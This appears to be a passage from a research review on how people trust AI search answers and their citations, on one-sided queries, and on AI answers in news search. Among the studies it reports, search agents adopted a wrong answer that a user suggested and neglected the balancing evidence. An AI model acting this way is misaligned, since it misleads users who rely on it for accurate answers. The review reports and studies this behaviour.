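| Highlighting of uncertain statements | 817 | −0.16 | −0.18 | −0.41 | −5.1 |
| Share of users who found such answers helpful | 857 | +0.02 (not significant) | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.43 | −1.7 |

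Li and Aral conclude that people trust generative search less than traditional search. Their main analysis supports this, but it treats the nine ratings from each person as if they came from nine different people. As a check, they shuffled the group assignments 500 times. Trust differences of 0.04 or more appeared in 27% of the shuffles, so chance could easily explain the gap. The gap in willingness to share remained statistically significant in this check (*p* = .024), as did the effects of links on trust (*p* = .030) and sharing (*p* = .044).

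There was almost no effect here, which contrasts with what people say about AI search in general. In a 2026 YouGov survey covered in Search Engine Journal's *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search*, trust in AI search was more than 40 percentage points lower than trust in search engines. Some people may distrust AI search in general but still believe the answer they are reading.

### Political division, personal stakes or neither

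Li and Aral took five of their queries from topics that were highly polarising in an earlier study's pretests. They based the other four on Pew's list of the top problems facing the United States.

| Topic of the query | Polarising in pretests | AI label lowered trust | AI label lowered willingness to share | Links raised trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control and crime | Yes | No | No | No |
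| Universal healthcare | Yes | No | No | No |
| Immigration and jobs | Yes | No | No | No |
| Civilian oversight of police | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Taxes on the wealthy | Yes | No | No | No |
| Policy to fight inflation | Not tested | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jobs replaced by AI | Not tested | No | No | Yes |
| How often adults need vaccines | Not tested | No | Yes | No |
| Harms of climate change | Not tested | No | Yes | No |

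"No" here means only that the difference was not statistically significant.

The AI label made a significant difference on three topics, none of them from the polarising set. Three topics picked at random from the nine would all fall outside that set about 5% of the time. This might suggest that the label matters less when a topic is divisive, perhaps because people are wary of any text about guns, whoever wrote it. But two of the three affected topics, climate change and vaccines, also divide Americans.

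Personal stakes do not explain the pattern well either. Prices and vaccines affect nearly everyone, but so does healthcare, where the label made no measurable difference. Li and Aral did not ask participants how much each topic mattered to them.

The label's effect on willingness to share may not differ between topics. If the label lowered willingness by the same 0.14 points on every topic, each topic would have roughly a 39% chance of showing a significant effect, given the size of the groups and the spread of the ratings. We would then expect three or four of the nine topics to show one, and three did. Li and Aral tested whether the effect varied between topics and found no evidence that it did (*p* = .65 after correction for multiple tests).

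The label's effect on trust did vary in the same test (*p* = .03), so the result for inflation may be specific to that query. One possible reason is that the answer wrongly recommended raising government spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for deflation. People who knew that AI had written it may have been quicker to suspect a mistake. However, the label did not significantly lower trust in the vaccine answer, which was also wrong. That answer limited a ten-yearly booster to people aged 19 to 26, while its source recommended the booster for a much wider age range.

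Nine topics are too few to separate these explanations, especially with only one text for each. The wording of the queries also differed. All five polarising queries included two opposite outcomes, such as whether gun control leads to more or less crime, while "jobs replaced by ai" is just a phrase. A difference between the two sets could come from the wording, the quality of the answers or the topics themselves. A better test would use dozens of topics with several answers each, and measure both public division and personal stakes.

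The sample also limits what the experiment can show about politics. It matched the US population fairly well on gender and ethnicity, but 58% of participants leaned Democratic and only 24% Republican. Republicans trusted the AI answers more than Democrats did. Participants did not give their own opinions on the nine topics, so the data can't show whether they distrusted answers they disagreed with.

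The topic affected trust much more than the label did. In all six groups, people trusted the text on climate change most and the text on gun control least. The standard deviation of average trust across topics was about a third of a point, roughly eight times the effect of the label.

Ding and colleagues found that people who asked a chatbot their own questions were no more likely to inspect the citations on political questions than on other kinds. They also trusted the answers to political questions more, by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. After reading the questions, the researchers suspected that people had often worded them to suit their existing views. This would fit the study of experts, who checked much less when a question favoured their own side.

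### What the clicks meant

Li and Aral report that people who trusted AI answers more clicked more and spent less time on them, perhaps because they read less critically. Both relationships are very weak, with trust accounting for roughly 0.1% of the variation in each. Each extra point of trust was associated with 0.11 more clicks, compared with an average of about 8.5 per page, and 1.1 fewer seconds, compared with an average of about 51.

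Most of these clicks were also unrelated to sources. The researchers counted every click on the page, including those for the six ratings each page asked for, so a participant who never opened a link would still have clicked at least six times. Only one of the five AI groups had source links on these pages. The finding therefore doesn't show that trusting people open more sources.

Comparing the groups is more informative because the researchers assigned them at random. Source links added about a third of a click and six seconds per page relative to the comparison group. If all the extra clicks were on links, people opened roughly one source for every three answers. But the comparison group made 0.41 to 0.57 more clicks per page than the four other groups without source links, for no obvious reason. Measured against those four groups, links added 0.74 to 0.89 clicks per page, so the number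 of source clicks is quite uncertain.

People with links spent longer than the other groups on their first three pages, but the difference later shrank, as did the difference in clicks. Looking only at the first page might therefore overstate how much links encourage careful reading.

Links raised both clicks and trust. This is compatible with Ding and colleagues' finding that people who checked citations trusted the answers less. Suppose readers give an answer without links an average trust rating of 4.8. With links, 20% of readers click and rate it 4.6, while the other 80% rate it 5.0, for an average of 4.92. Average trust rises even though the readers who click are more sceptical than those who don't.

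Clicks can therefore be a sign of scepticism among people using the same page, but they are a poor guide when the pages differ. A search company that makes its links more prominent may get more clicks even if its readers have become less sceptical on average. Comparisons between chatbots have the same problem. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users hovered over about 22% of references and clicked about 12%, the highest rates of any system tested. These users may have been more doubtful, or ChatGPT's references may only have been easier to use. Satisfaction was mostly high across the systems, even those with less accurate references.

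### When the links were bad

To test whether the quality of links mattered, Li and Aral replaced one link in some of the answers shown to the group with links. The new link was broken on five topics and led to an irrelevant page on two. They left out inflation and vaccines because those answers already had faulty references. Each person saw a random mix of intact and altered answers, so the researchers could compare that person's ratings of both.

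A bad link lowered trust by a non-significant 0.02 points, and the margin of error rules out a drop much larger than 0.05. It also had no significant effect on willingness to share, clicks or reading time. People who saw a bad link on their first page, where they spent the most time, did not trust that answer or later ones measurably less.

The most likely explanation is that few people opened the bad link. Suppose each answer had three links and people opened one source for every three answers. About 11% of readers would open the bad link, and if each of them lowered their trust by a full point, the average would fall by 0.11 points. The experiment would probably have detected that drop, so either fewer people opened the link or those who did barely lowered their trust. The click counts can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't include which links people opened.

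Li and Aral describe the result as trust in links "even when they are hallucinated, invalid or broken." That is a little too broad, because each altered answer had only one bad link, and a reader who opened a different one might have found good support. The experiment doesn't show that people would be equally trusting if every citation were false.

The inflation answer is more worrying. It was wrong, and the title of an article it cited, "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", pointed to the mistake, since deflation is the opposite problem. Adding the links still raised trust, which is the closest the experiment comes to showing that citations increase over-reliance. However, participants only rated the answer and did not have to act on it.

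### Citations as a cue

A cue is something people use to judge an answer without examining its content. Citations can be a reasonable cue if answers with sources tend to be more accurate, but they become misleading when a system can add them without improving the answer.

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, real citations raised trust by 0.39 points out of ten and random ones by 0.13. People could tell the two apart only by checking them, which they seldom did, and the random citations they did check lowered trust by too little to explain most of the gap. The rest of the gap may be due to chance differences between the two groups, since this analysis also treated repeated ratings from the same person as independent.

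People also seemed to prefer answers with more citations in *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which collected about 12,000 votes from people who asked a question and chose between answers from two unnamed AI systems. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the claims. Citations to irrelevant pages were associated with winning almost as strongly as citations that supported the claim (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). These are correlations, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways.

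Researchers judging answers to scientific questions had different preferences. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons made by 102 researchers. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to be preferred, after adjusting for length and content. An answer that drew more evenly on a wider range of sources was 1.8 points more likely to be preferred. Expertise may make people less impressed by a long list of citations, but the contrast may also arise because these researchers were evaluating answers as a task and the two studies used different questions and statistical adjustments.

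### Education and experience with AI

Li and Aral did not measure how much people knew about the nine topics. They did ask about education, work and use of AI, which are rough indicators of general knowledge and familiarity with the tool. People trusted the AI answers more if they had a college degree, had worked in technology or often used generative AI.

Links, by contrast, raised trust more among people without a degree and people outside the technology industry. These readers may depend more on visible signs of quality because they find the text harder to judge. They also trusted the AI answers less to begin with, so their ratings had more room to rise.

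How often people used generative AI made no significant difference to the effect of links, so the paper's results do not support its conclusion that people with less experience of AI are among those whom links influence most. The explanation of how the system works had no overall effect on trust, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI.

These findings don't show that familiarity with AI makes people more careful. Frequent users were more trusting, and similarly, people who were comfortable with AI clicked less in the experiment that hid AI Overviews. People may use AI more because they trust it, or trust it more because it has worked well for them. Either way, experience with AI is a poor substitute for knowledge of the topic, since a programmer who uses a chatbot every day may not know how often adults need a tetanus booster.

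### How often people now meet AI answers

Google has expanded AI Overviews since the experiment. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same 11,372 queries in late 2024 and in the second half of 2025. Because the queries did not change, any increase had to come from Google. Overviews appeared in seven countries in 2024 and in 229 of the 243 countries and territories tested a year later. In the United States, the share of queries with an Overview rose from 42% to 67%.

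The increase varied by topic. In the original seven countries, the share rose from 51% to about 72% for health queries and from 5% to about 16% for shopping. It rose most for Covid queries, from 1% to 66%, but there were only 74 of them.

Aral and colleagues attribute the change on Covid to US politics, because President Trump reversed the previous administration's approach to online misinformation in January 2025. They write that the change happened "almost overnight", but their measurements were many months apart and can't show when it happened. Google may also have become more confident in its answers. Only 50% of the Covid answers displayed citations, compared with 92% of answers to other queries, so readers who wanted to check often had nothing to click.

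About two-thirds of the queries behind these percentages were questions, many from collections that researchers use to test question-answering systems, so the percentages don't describe everyday searching. Xu and colleagues measured AI Overviews in 2026 using 55,393 trending US searches, of which only 8% were questions. Overviews appeared on 13.7% of all these searches but on 64.7% of the questions. The figure for questions is fairly close to the 74% that Aral and colleagues found in the original seven countries in 2025.

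Aral and colleagues found more low-credibility websites among the sources cited in Overviews than among the ordinary results, while Xu and colleagues found the cited websites more credible on average. Aral and colleagues had credibility ratings for only about a fifth of the websites. Xu and colleagues had scores for 60% of the citations and 49% of the ordinary results, so their comparison covers more of what readers would see, but only for trending searches.

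The evidence is less clear on how often people see AI answers on disputed questions. Aral and colleagues have no separate category for politics. Xu and colleagues found Overviews on 26.6% of health searches but only 7.5% of political ones. Google says it limits Overviews on sensitive topics, which may explain part of the difference. Search wording may also contribute, because searching for a politician's name is much less likely to produce an Overview than asking about that politician's policies.

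## Controversial questions: what people ask and what AI answers show

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers supplied the question, but in everyday use people write their own, and on a disputed topic the wording can affect the answer. Selective exposure is psychologists' term for the tendency to prefer information that agrees with one's views. In conventional search, this tendency can affect which links people open. A chatbot writes a single answer, so the tendency may instead affect how people word the question.

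### Asking a search engine or a chatbot

Sharma, Liao and Xiao looked for this in two experiments in *Generative Echo Chamber* (2024). In the first, 115 participants in the United States, recruited through Prolific, each researched one of three topics: universal health care, federal funding for sanctuary cities (which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement), or the cancellation of student debt. Before starting, they rated their attitude to the topic on a six-point scale with no midpoint, so everyone had to take a side.

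Researchers randomly assigned 40 people to a conventional search engine, 38 to a chatbot built on GPT-4, and 37 to the same chatbot with links to its sources. For each topic, all three systems drew on the same 47 documents, of which 18 were in favour, 20 against and nine neutral. Participants entered at least three queries and wrote a short essay. They then rated their attitude again and judged two new articles, one agreeing with their original view and one opposing it.

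The researchers labelled every query as favouring the person's view, opposing it or neither. They measured confirmatory querying as the percentage of queries that favoured the person's view minus the percentage that opposed it. Someone with three queries favouring their view and two opposing it would score 60 − 40 = 20 points.

| | Search engine | Chatbot | Chatbot with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory querying (points) | 1.5 | 15.0 | 16.2 |
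| Attitude change towards own side | 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Essay sentences for own side minus those against (points) | 35.4 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| Extra agreement with the article on own side | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 |
| Extra trust in the article on own side | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

People using a chatbot asked more one-sided questions, and links to sources did not change this. Participants entered three or four queries each, so the 15-point difference means only about one extra query favouring their own side for every two people. Most queries probably took neither side.

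The people using the search engine may not have been any more open-minded. Keywords such as "sanctuary cities funding" don't reveal an opinion, but people write to a chatbot in sentences, which can. One participant complained to the chatbot that American colleges were overpriced and greedy, and asked whether that wasn't the real issue.

On average, search engine users clicked 4.48 links to articles that agreed with them and 3.28 to articles that didn't, so 58% of these clicks were on articles they agreed with. Chatbot users spent 117 seconds reading answers that agreed with them and 79 seconds on answers that didn't, or 60% of that time on answers they agreed with. Clicks and seconds are different measures, but the similar percentages suggest that when people use chatbots, selective exposure may partly shift from which links they choose to how they word their questions.

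The results for opinions are mixed. Attitudes hardly moved in any group, and the essays were equally one-sided in all three. But chatbot users favoured the article on their own side more strongly, which Sharma and colleagues interpret as a form of polarisation. The chatbot groups may instead have happened to include more people with strong opinions. The analysis adjusted for initial attitude, but if it used the plain rating from 1 to 6, it would not have adjusted for strength of opinion, because 1 and 6 are equally strong views.

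Participants' average rating of their familiarity with the topic rose from 3.34 out of 5 before searching to 3.86 afterward, with a similar increase in each group. The researchers used these ratings only to confirm that people felt they had learned something. They did not test whether people more familiar with the topic asked less one-sided questions, although they had the data to do so.

Later work has not settled whether chatbots make questions more one-sided. The 2025 experiment by He and Liu used a similar essay task on controversial topics, but it compared ways of displaying sources in a chatbot and had no conventional search group. Participants clicked references at similar rates in both studies. The average in the experiments by Sharma and colleagues was 0.43 clicks per session, within He and Liu's range of 0.32 to 0.85.

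### When the chatbot takes a side

For their second experiment, Sharma and colleagues built chatbots that leaned towards or against the user's view. Each chatbot retrieved only neutral documents and documents from one side, and was instructed to favour that side. The researchers recruited 148 new people and reused the 75 chatbot users from the first experiment as the neutral group. That makes 223 participants, although the paper's introduction gives 213.

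| | Chatbot on the user's side | Neutral chatbot | Chatbot on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory querying (points) | 42.9 | 15.6 | 12.3 |
| Attitude change towards own side | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Essay sentences for own side minus those against (points) | 51.7 | 34.8 | 15.6 |
| Extra agreement with the article on own side | 2.44 | 1.84 | 1.51 |

One-sided querying differed by about 31 points between the groups using the two biased chatbots. Participants typed their first query before seeing any answer, so the chatbot's bias could only have affected later queries. If first queries were equally one-sided in both groups, later queries must have differed by about 40 points.

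Part of this may have come from users asking follow-up questions. If a chatbot mentions an argument for sanctuary cities and a supporter asks to hear more, that counts as a confirmatory query. But a chatbot that argued the other side should then have prompted questions about its own arguments and lowered confirmatory querying, which was nearly the same in that group as in the neutral group. People seem to have followed up only on arguments they liked.

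People also noticed bias mainly when it went against them. On a scale where 3 meant unbiased, they rated the neutral chatbot 3.05 and the one slanted toward their view 3.28, a difference that could be due to chance. They rated the one slanted against their view clearly lower, at 2.64. Readers who don't notice that an answer is slanted have less reason to open its sources.

Evidence that the friendly chatbot changed opinions is weaker. Its users moved 0.27 points further towards their own side on the six-point scale, and the difference from the neutral group was just short of statistical significance (*p* = .053). The neutral group had also taken part earlier, so the researchers did not randomly assign people between it and the other two groups.

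The opposing chatbot made essays more balanced but did not soften attitudes. People can include an argument in an essay because they have just read it, without being persuaded by it.

### A narrow query and its opposite

Sharma and colleagues let people write their own queries, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a query from the views of the person who wrote it. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, separated the two by assigning queries at random in some of their 21 studies. They call a query "narrow" if it leans towards a particular answer.

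In one study, researchers randomly assigned people to search Google for either "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad", so the two groups should have started with similar opinions on average. After reading the results, those who had searched for "good" rated nuclear energy 1.39 standard deviations more favourably than those who had searched for "bad".

That is a large effect. If opinions in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the "good" group would be more favourable than one from the "bad" group about 84% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

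The search wording alone might have influenced people, or they might have guessed what the researchers wanted. To test this, Leung and Urminsky showed 251 people identical Google results about caffeine but told them the results came from a search for its benefits, its risks or both. Beliefs did not differ measurably between these groups, so the results themselves seem to have been the main cause.

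The researchers repeated the test with answers from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). For nuclear energy, the difference between the groups was 0.50 standard deviations, or 64% in the same comparison. The answers acknowledged the other side, which may explain why the effect was smaller than with Google. But for future petrol prices, the effects were almost equal (0.54 with Google and 0.53 with ChatGPT), and for future crime rates, ChatGPT's was larger (0.53 against 0.29). These were separate studies with different participants, so they don't show which tool influences people more.

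Most people didn't write slanted queries when they chose their own words. When 768 people wrote a search term for each of six topics, the share of terms that leaned either way ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus, with nuclear energy at 17%. The terms tended to lean towards what people already believed, but the correlations were weak, from 0.13 to 0.24. The correlation was higher (0.34) when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of those people said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed, so most of the slant was probably unintentional, unless people were reluctant to admit it.

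Some evidence also comes from real searches on a divisive subject. Between the US presidential election of November 2020 and the inauguration, people in states with a higher Republican vote share searched relatively more for "Trump win" or "Trump won" than for the same phrases about Biden (*r* = 0.53). This comparison is between states, so it doesn't show how any individual voted or searched.

### Why broader results worked better than advice

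In one study, searching again did not appear to correct a narrow first search. Leung and Urminsky asked some participants to do a second search about caffeine and health, and these participants' final beliefs were tied to their initial ones at least as closely as those of people who searched once. With 130 participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

Asking people to think about the opposite search term helped more. The researchers told 431 people to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. Before searching, half had to consider how their beliefs might differ if they used the opposite term. The rest got this question only after giving their opinion. Asking it before the search reduced the gap in beliefs between the people who searched for benefits and those who searched for risks from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale, so about half of the effect remained.

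The researchers then changed the results instead. In one study, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. Some got a ChatGPT answer written to be as relevant and accurate as possible, and others got one of similar length written to cover several perspectives. People who read the broader answer were more positive about ageing afterwards than those who read the other one (3.98 against 3.40), and they found their answer just as useful and relevant. Studies with a search engine also found that broader results changed average beliefs.

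Leung and Urminsky's explanation depends on distinguishing confirmation bias in the questions people ask from confirmation bias in how they treat evidence once they see it. If people dismissed evidence that contradicted their beliefs, broader results would make little difference. On these topics, they apparently accepted opposing evidence when they saw it, but their queries had kept it out of the results. A broader answer shows people the missing evidence, whereas a warning leaves them to imagine it or look for it themselves.

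This is plausible, but no study directly compared the advice with the broader results. The studies of broader results also mostly measured whether average beliefs changed, not whether they became more accurate or whether people with mistaken beliefs changed the most.

Prior beliefs still mattered in another of their studies, in which 751 people rated their beliefs about caffeine before and after a Google search. Among those using their own search terms, people whose initial beliefs differed by one point still differed by 0.64 points afterwards, on average. The difference was 0.55 points among those who had to search for both benefits and risks. The direction of people's own search terms accounted for only about 0.045 of the 0.64, or 7%, so most of the persistence of their beliefs had other causes.

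The researchers chose caffeine, a mild topic, partly because people's beliefs about it are easy to change, and they expect broader results to have less effect on politically polarised issues. The experiment with the opposing chatbot fits that expectation, since people who encountered the other side's arguments on health care or sanctuary cities hardly changed their attitudes.

AI search can broaden a query without the user asking. Leung and Urminsky found that Microsoft's AI-powered Bing turned "nuclear energy is good" into a search for "nuclear energy pros and cons". It did not do this consistently, and the narrow search effect for caffeine also appeared on Bing in a test with 296 people.

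### How often Google answers debate questions

Whether this matters on Google depends partly on how often disputed questions produce an AI Overview. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) submitted 11,500 queries to Google in December 2025, including 1,000 debate questions such as whether the law should protect LGBT rights. They also submitted the queries to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google chatbot model, with web search switched on.

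Overviews appeared for roughly 92% of the debate questions, compared with 65.6% of all queries. The paper shows the rate for debate questions only in a chart, so the 92% is an estimate from its other figures. Overviews appeared for about 7,544 queries in total, and the other eight sets account for about 6,624 of these, which leaves roughly 920 of the 1,000 debate questions.

This seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues' finding that only 7.5% of political searches produced an Overview, but they used trending searches, many of them names or short phrases in the news. When Grossman and colleagues tried trending searches, only 8.1% produced an Overview. When they asked what individual members of Congress and recent runners-up were known for, 93.8% of the searches did. Google therefore doesn't withhold Overviews from political searches in general.

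Of the Overviews on debate questions, 33.4% opened with a yes or a no. The questions they answered this way included:

- whether the military should include robots
- whether doctors should use AI for medical diagnoses
- whether governments should restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming
- whether immigration laws need reform

Only 5.6% of Gemini's answers opened like this. Google says Overviews also use a Gemini model, so the difference probably comes more from how Google set up each product than from what language models can do.

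An answer that opens with "yes" may still go on to give the arguments against. But Google cuts off long Overviews until the reader clicks to expand them, so some people will read the verdict without the qualifications. The questions were neutrally worded, unlike the leading ones in the audits by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, so an Overview can take a side even if the user doesn't. Some of these questions may be less divisive than others, though, and a "yes" to immigration reform could please people who want opposite reforms.

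Grossman and colleagues also checked how credible the sources were, but only for the questions about politicians. They used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets, and counted a medium or low rating as questionable. Among the sources with a rating, 11.4% of those in AI Overviews were questionable, compared with 10.6% in the ordinary results and 15.0% in Gemini's answers. Very few had a low rating (0.5%, 0.2% and 0.6%, respectively).

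The difference between Overviews and ordinary results is less than one source in a hundred. The ratings cover only about half of the sources, so the difference could easily change with fuller coverage. Xu and colleagues used a different scoring system and trending political searches, and found that the sites cited in Overviews were more credible on average than those in the ordinary results (0.737 against 0.636). Neither audit gives readers much reason to distrust an Overview on politics because of the websites it cites. Gemini's figure is more concerning, and its sources on politicians included more pages from Fandom, a host of fan-written wikis, and Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia.

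### Fewer hedges and uneven use of sources

An answer can cite good sources and still leave out their doubts or disagreements. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined this by comparing AI Overviews with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, with and without web search. The study used 11,000 real Google queries, 1,000 on each of 11 subjects.

The researchers measured hedging as the share of words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". It was 2.5% in answers from GPT-4o-mini without search, 1.5% with search and 1.0% in AI Overviews. Compared with GPT-4o-mini without search, hedging was 40% lower with search and 60% lower in AI Overviews. The paper's headline claim that search reduces hedging by up to 60% is based on the AI Overviews figure.

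The 40% figure compares the same model with and without search, but the answers with search were longer, averaging 140 words instead of 87. Multiplying length by the share of hedging words gives about 2.2 hedging words per answer without search and 2.1 with it, so the model hedged about as often per answer but added more unhedged text. Overviews, at 83 words, had about 0.8 hedging words each, which is a real drop per answer. But Google's model wrote them, so the drop can't be attributed to search alone.

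Huang and colleagues write that search preserves the language of confidence, but words such as "always" and "never" also became rarer. They fell by 30% with search and by half in Overviews, less than hedges did. The ratio of certain to tentative words rose from 0.39 to 0.49.

None of this shows that AI answers are more confident than their sources, because the comparison is with another AI answer, not the cited pages. The queries also came from a collection of mostly factual questions from around 2018, and many of them, such as the date of the first mobile phone call, need no hedge. The finding would matter more for questions on which experts disagree, but Huang and colleagues did not analyze those separately.

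They also tested whether answers used their cited sources evenly. They split a sample of answers into single facts and had a language model estimate how well each cited page supported each fact. They then compared each page's score with the average for all the pages cited in the same answer. In AI Overviews:

- Wikipedia pages scored 5.4 percentage points above average.
- Pages with a negative tone scored 13.8 points below average.
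- Social media and forum pages scored 22.1 points below average.

An Overview may therefore cite a Reddit discussion but contain little of what people wrote there, so its list of sources can suggest a wider range of views than the text reflects. The method may explain part of the forum result, because it scored each page by its best-matching passage. This tended to favor long pages, which have more passages, and many forum posts are short. Averaging over all passages largely removed this bias.

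The result for negative pages could matter on disputed topics if those pages contain the case against something, but a negative tone doesn't establish a page's position. Pages for and against stricter gun laws may both be full of grim statistics. Huang and colleagues did not label the sides of any debate, so their audit can't show whether Overviews leave one out.

### Does the answer follow the question?

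The narrow search effect on chatbots depends on answers changing with the wording of the question. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked GPT-5's deep research mode about the same debate twice, with each question favouring a different side. Both times, the report supported the side that the question favoured. This is only one example, and the high rates of one-sided answers in their audit don't by themselves show how often answers would switch sides when the wording changed.

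*Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested this more broadly, across nine language models and several countries and topics. Questions worded in favour of a position moved the models' stated views 0.74 points towards it from a survey baseline, while questions worded against it moved them 0.23 points the other way. If the chatbots people use for search behave similarly, leading questions from both sides would get more sympathetic answers, but the effect would be larger for questions worded in favour. The study's design can't show why the two shifts differ in size.

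Wording can also affect what an AI system reads before it answers. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which AI agents searched an artificial collection of documents with balanced evidence for a right and a wrong answer. Suggesting the wrong answer before the search lowered accuracy by as much as 43.5 percentage points, though the effect varied greatly between models. The agents mostly adopted the wrong answer instead of expressing doubt. With Qwen3-Next, the suggestion had more effect on which documents the agent opened than on which ones its searches found.

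The tests can't show whether the agents looked for confirmation, trusted the user or tried to please them. Whatever the reason, a user who puts a mistaken belief into a question may get an answer that neglects the evidence against it. The cited sources would then be a poor check, because they may not include the neglected pages.

Rewording a query can change the sources even when the new wording expresses no opinion. Grossman and colleagues made small edits to 200 queries, such as replacing "what is" with "what's", and measured the similarity between ranked lists of sources on a scale from 0 to 1. For AI Overviews, it was 0.69 when they ran the same query twice and 0.49 after an edit. For ordinary results, it fell from 0.86 to 0.74. Anyone who compares the answers to two opposite questions therefore needs to repeat each question several times, because some of the difference will be random.

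### From a one-sided question to an unchecked answer

These findings suggest that a person's view shapes the question they ask, the question shapes the answer, and an answer that agrees with them gives them little reason to check it. Researchers have measured most of these effects separately, some much better than others.

| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| People's views shape their questions | Measured, but the correlations are weak |
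| One-sided questions get one-sided answers | Measured with questions that researchers wrote |
| One-sided answers change beliefs | Measured, mostly on topics that aren't very divisive |
| People check agreeable answers less | Measured in 21 experts, with assigned questions |
| People accept more false claims as a result | Inferred |

The fourth link, between agreeing with an answer and checking fewer sources, matters most for over-reliance. The experts opened far fewer sources when a question suited their own view, but the general public may behave differently with questions of their own. Sharma and colleagues recorded clicks on references but did not report whether people clicked less when the answer agreed with them. They did find that people overlooked bias in their own favour, which makes the link more likely but is not a direct test of it.

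No study has measured whether people over-rely more on AI answers that agree with their views. A one-sided answer may contain no false claims, so researchers would have to put the same number of errors into answers that agree and disagree with people's views, then count how many errors people believed in each case.

A rough calculation suggests that one search would have little effect on the public as a whole. For nuclear energy, 17% of people wrote a search term that leaned for or against it. With ChatGPT, opposite questions produced opinions 0.50 standard deviations apart, so each question might move people a moderate amount, about 0.25 standard deviations, from where a neutral question would leave them. Even if all of the 17% leaned towards their own view, the average movement would be 0.17 × 0.25, or about 0.04 standard deviations, because the other 83% would not move.

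The effect could be larger in a long conversation, because people who got agreeable answers went on to ask more one-sided questions. But the effect may depend on the chatbot's answers leaning the same way as the user's questions. In the first experiment by Sharma and colleagues, the chatbot had instructions to stay neutral and a balanced set of documents. People who asked it one-sided questions wrote essays that were no more one-sided than those of people who had used a search engine.

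## Whether AI search narrows or widens what people read

A one-sided answer narrows what someone reads about a single question. AI search might also narrow the range of subjects people read about, or leave them with less in common. Eli Pariser called this danger the "filter bubble" in 2011, when the worry was about algorithms that choose what each person sees online. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analysed an experiment on a news site and concluded that AI answers had the opposite effect. Much of that conclusion depends on counting an answer as read if it appeared on the screen.

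### The experiment at The Washington Post

The Washington Post tested AI answers in its website's search from 1 October to 7 November 2024, a period that included the US presidential election. When a reader first searched the site, the newspaper assigned their browser to one of two groups. One group of 26,639 readers saw the usual ranked list of Post articles. The other group, of 10,922 readers, also saw an AI answer above the list, citing up to five articles. Both groups searched the same archive.

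Lee and colleagues analysed the records but did not run the test, and the newspaper did not disclose its assignment code. The groups differed slightly before their first search, but adjusting for this hardly changed the results. However, the researchers' filter for automated traffic removed 23% of the ordinary-search group but only 17% of the AI group. One possible explanation is that the proportion of readers assigned to AI answers varied by day, and bots may have been more common on days when it was lower. Another is that the filter was based partly on how people searched, which the AI answers could have affected.

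### More searches, fewer articles per search

| Average | Ordinary search | With AI answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches per reader | 1.746 | 2.260 | +29.4% |
| Article consumption per search | 0.781 | 0.638 | −18.2% |
| Article consumption per reader | 1.363 | 1.443 | +5.9% |

"Article consumption" is roughly the number of articles opened, leaving out the fifth or so that the researchers could not assign to a topic.

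Readers with AI answers searched 29.4% more often but opened 18.2% fewer articles per search. Together, these changes meant readers opened about 6% more articles on average (1.294 × 0.818 = 1.058), with a margin of error from 1.7% to 10.1%. Searches had to rise by 22% (1 / 0.818 = 1.22) to make up for the drop in articles per search, so the gain was fairly narrow.

The multiplication doesn't show that the extra searches caused the extra reading. Some people may have searched again because the answer interested them, and others because it didn't address what they had asked.

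| What the reader did next | Ordinary search | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Opened an article from the ordinary results | 52.9% | 32.1% |
| Opened an article cited in an AI answer | not applicable | 14.3% |
| Searched again | 10.4% | 21.6% |
| Browsed elsewhere on the site | 15.5% | 10.8% |
| Ended the session | 21.1% | 21.3% |

Immediate follow-up searches rose from about 0.18 to 0.49 per reader, which accounts for three-fifths of the increase in searching.

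Readers opened a cited article after about one search in seven, compared with 1% of visits in Pew's Google data. But Lee and colleagues counted an article as cited if an AI answer had cited it earlier in the session, even when the reader opened it from the ordinary list. The records also don't show whether readers were checking the answer or wanted the full story.

The share of searches that ended a session was nearly the same in both groups, whereas Chapekis and colleagues found that Google users stopped browsing more often when an Overview appeared. But the two measures differ, because a Post session ended after 30 minutes without activity on the site, even if the reader had left to compare the answer with another newspaper.

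### How the researchers measured breadth and common ground

Lee and colleagues sorted 370,654 articles into 58 news topics using a topic model, a program that groups texts by their vocabulary. An article could belong to several topics, so one about a court ruling on abortion might be weighted 0.6 for abortion and 0.4 for the Supreme Court.

They then measured three things. Shared consumption is the amount people read about the 14 topics that reached the most readers in the ordinary-search group. Popularity is the share of reading that went to the ten most-read topics. The third measure, the effective number of topics, captures how evenly people spread their reading:

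effective number = e^(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

Here *p* is the share of reading on each topic. Someone who divides their reading equally among four topics scores 4. Someone who spends 70% on one topic and 10% on each of the other three scores about 2.6.

The results look quite different when only opened articles count:

| | Ordinary search | With AI answers: articles only | With AI answers: articles and answers |
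|---|---|---|---|
| Shared consumption per reader | 0.676 | 0.685 | 1.144 |
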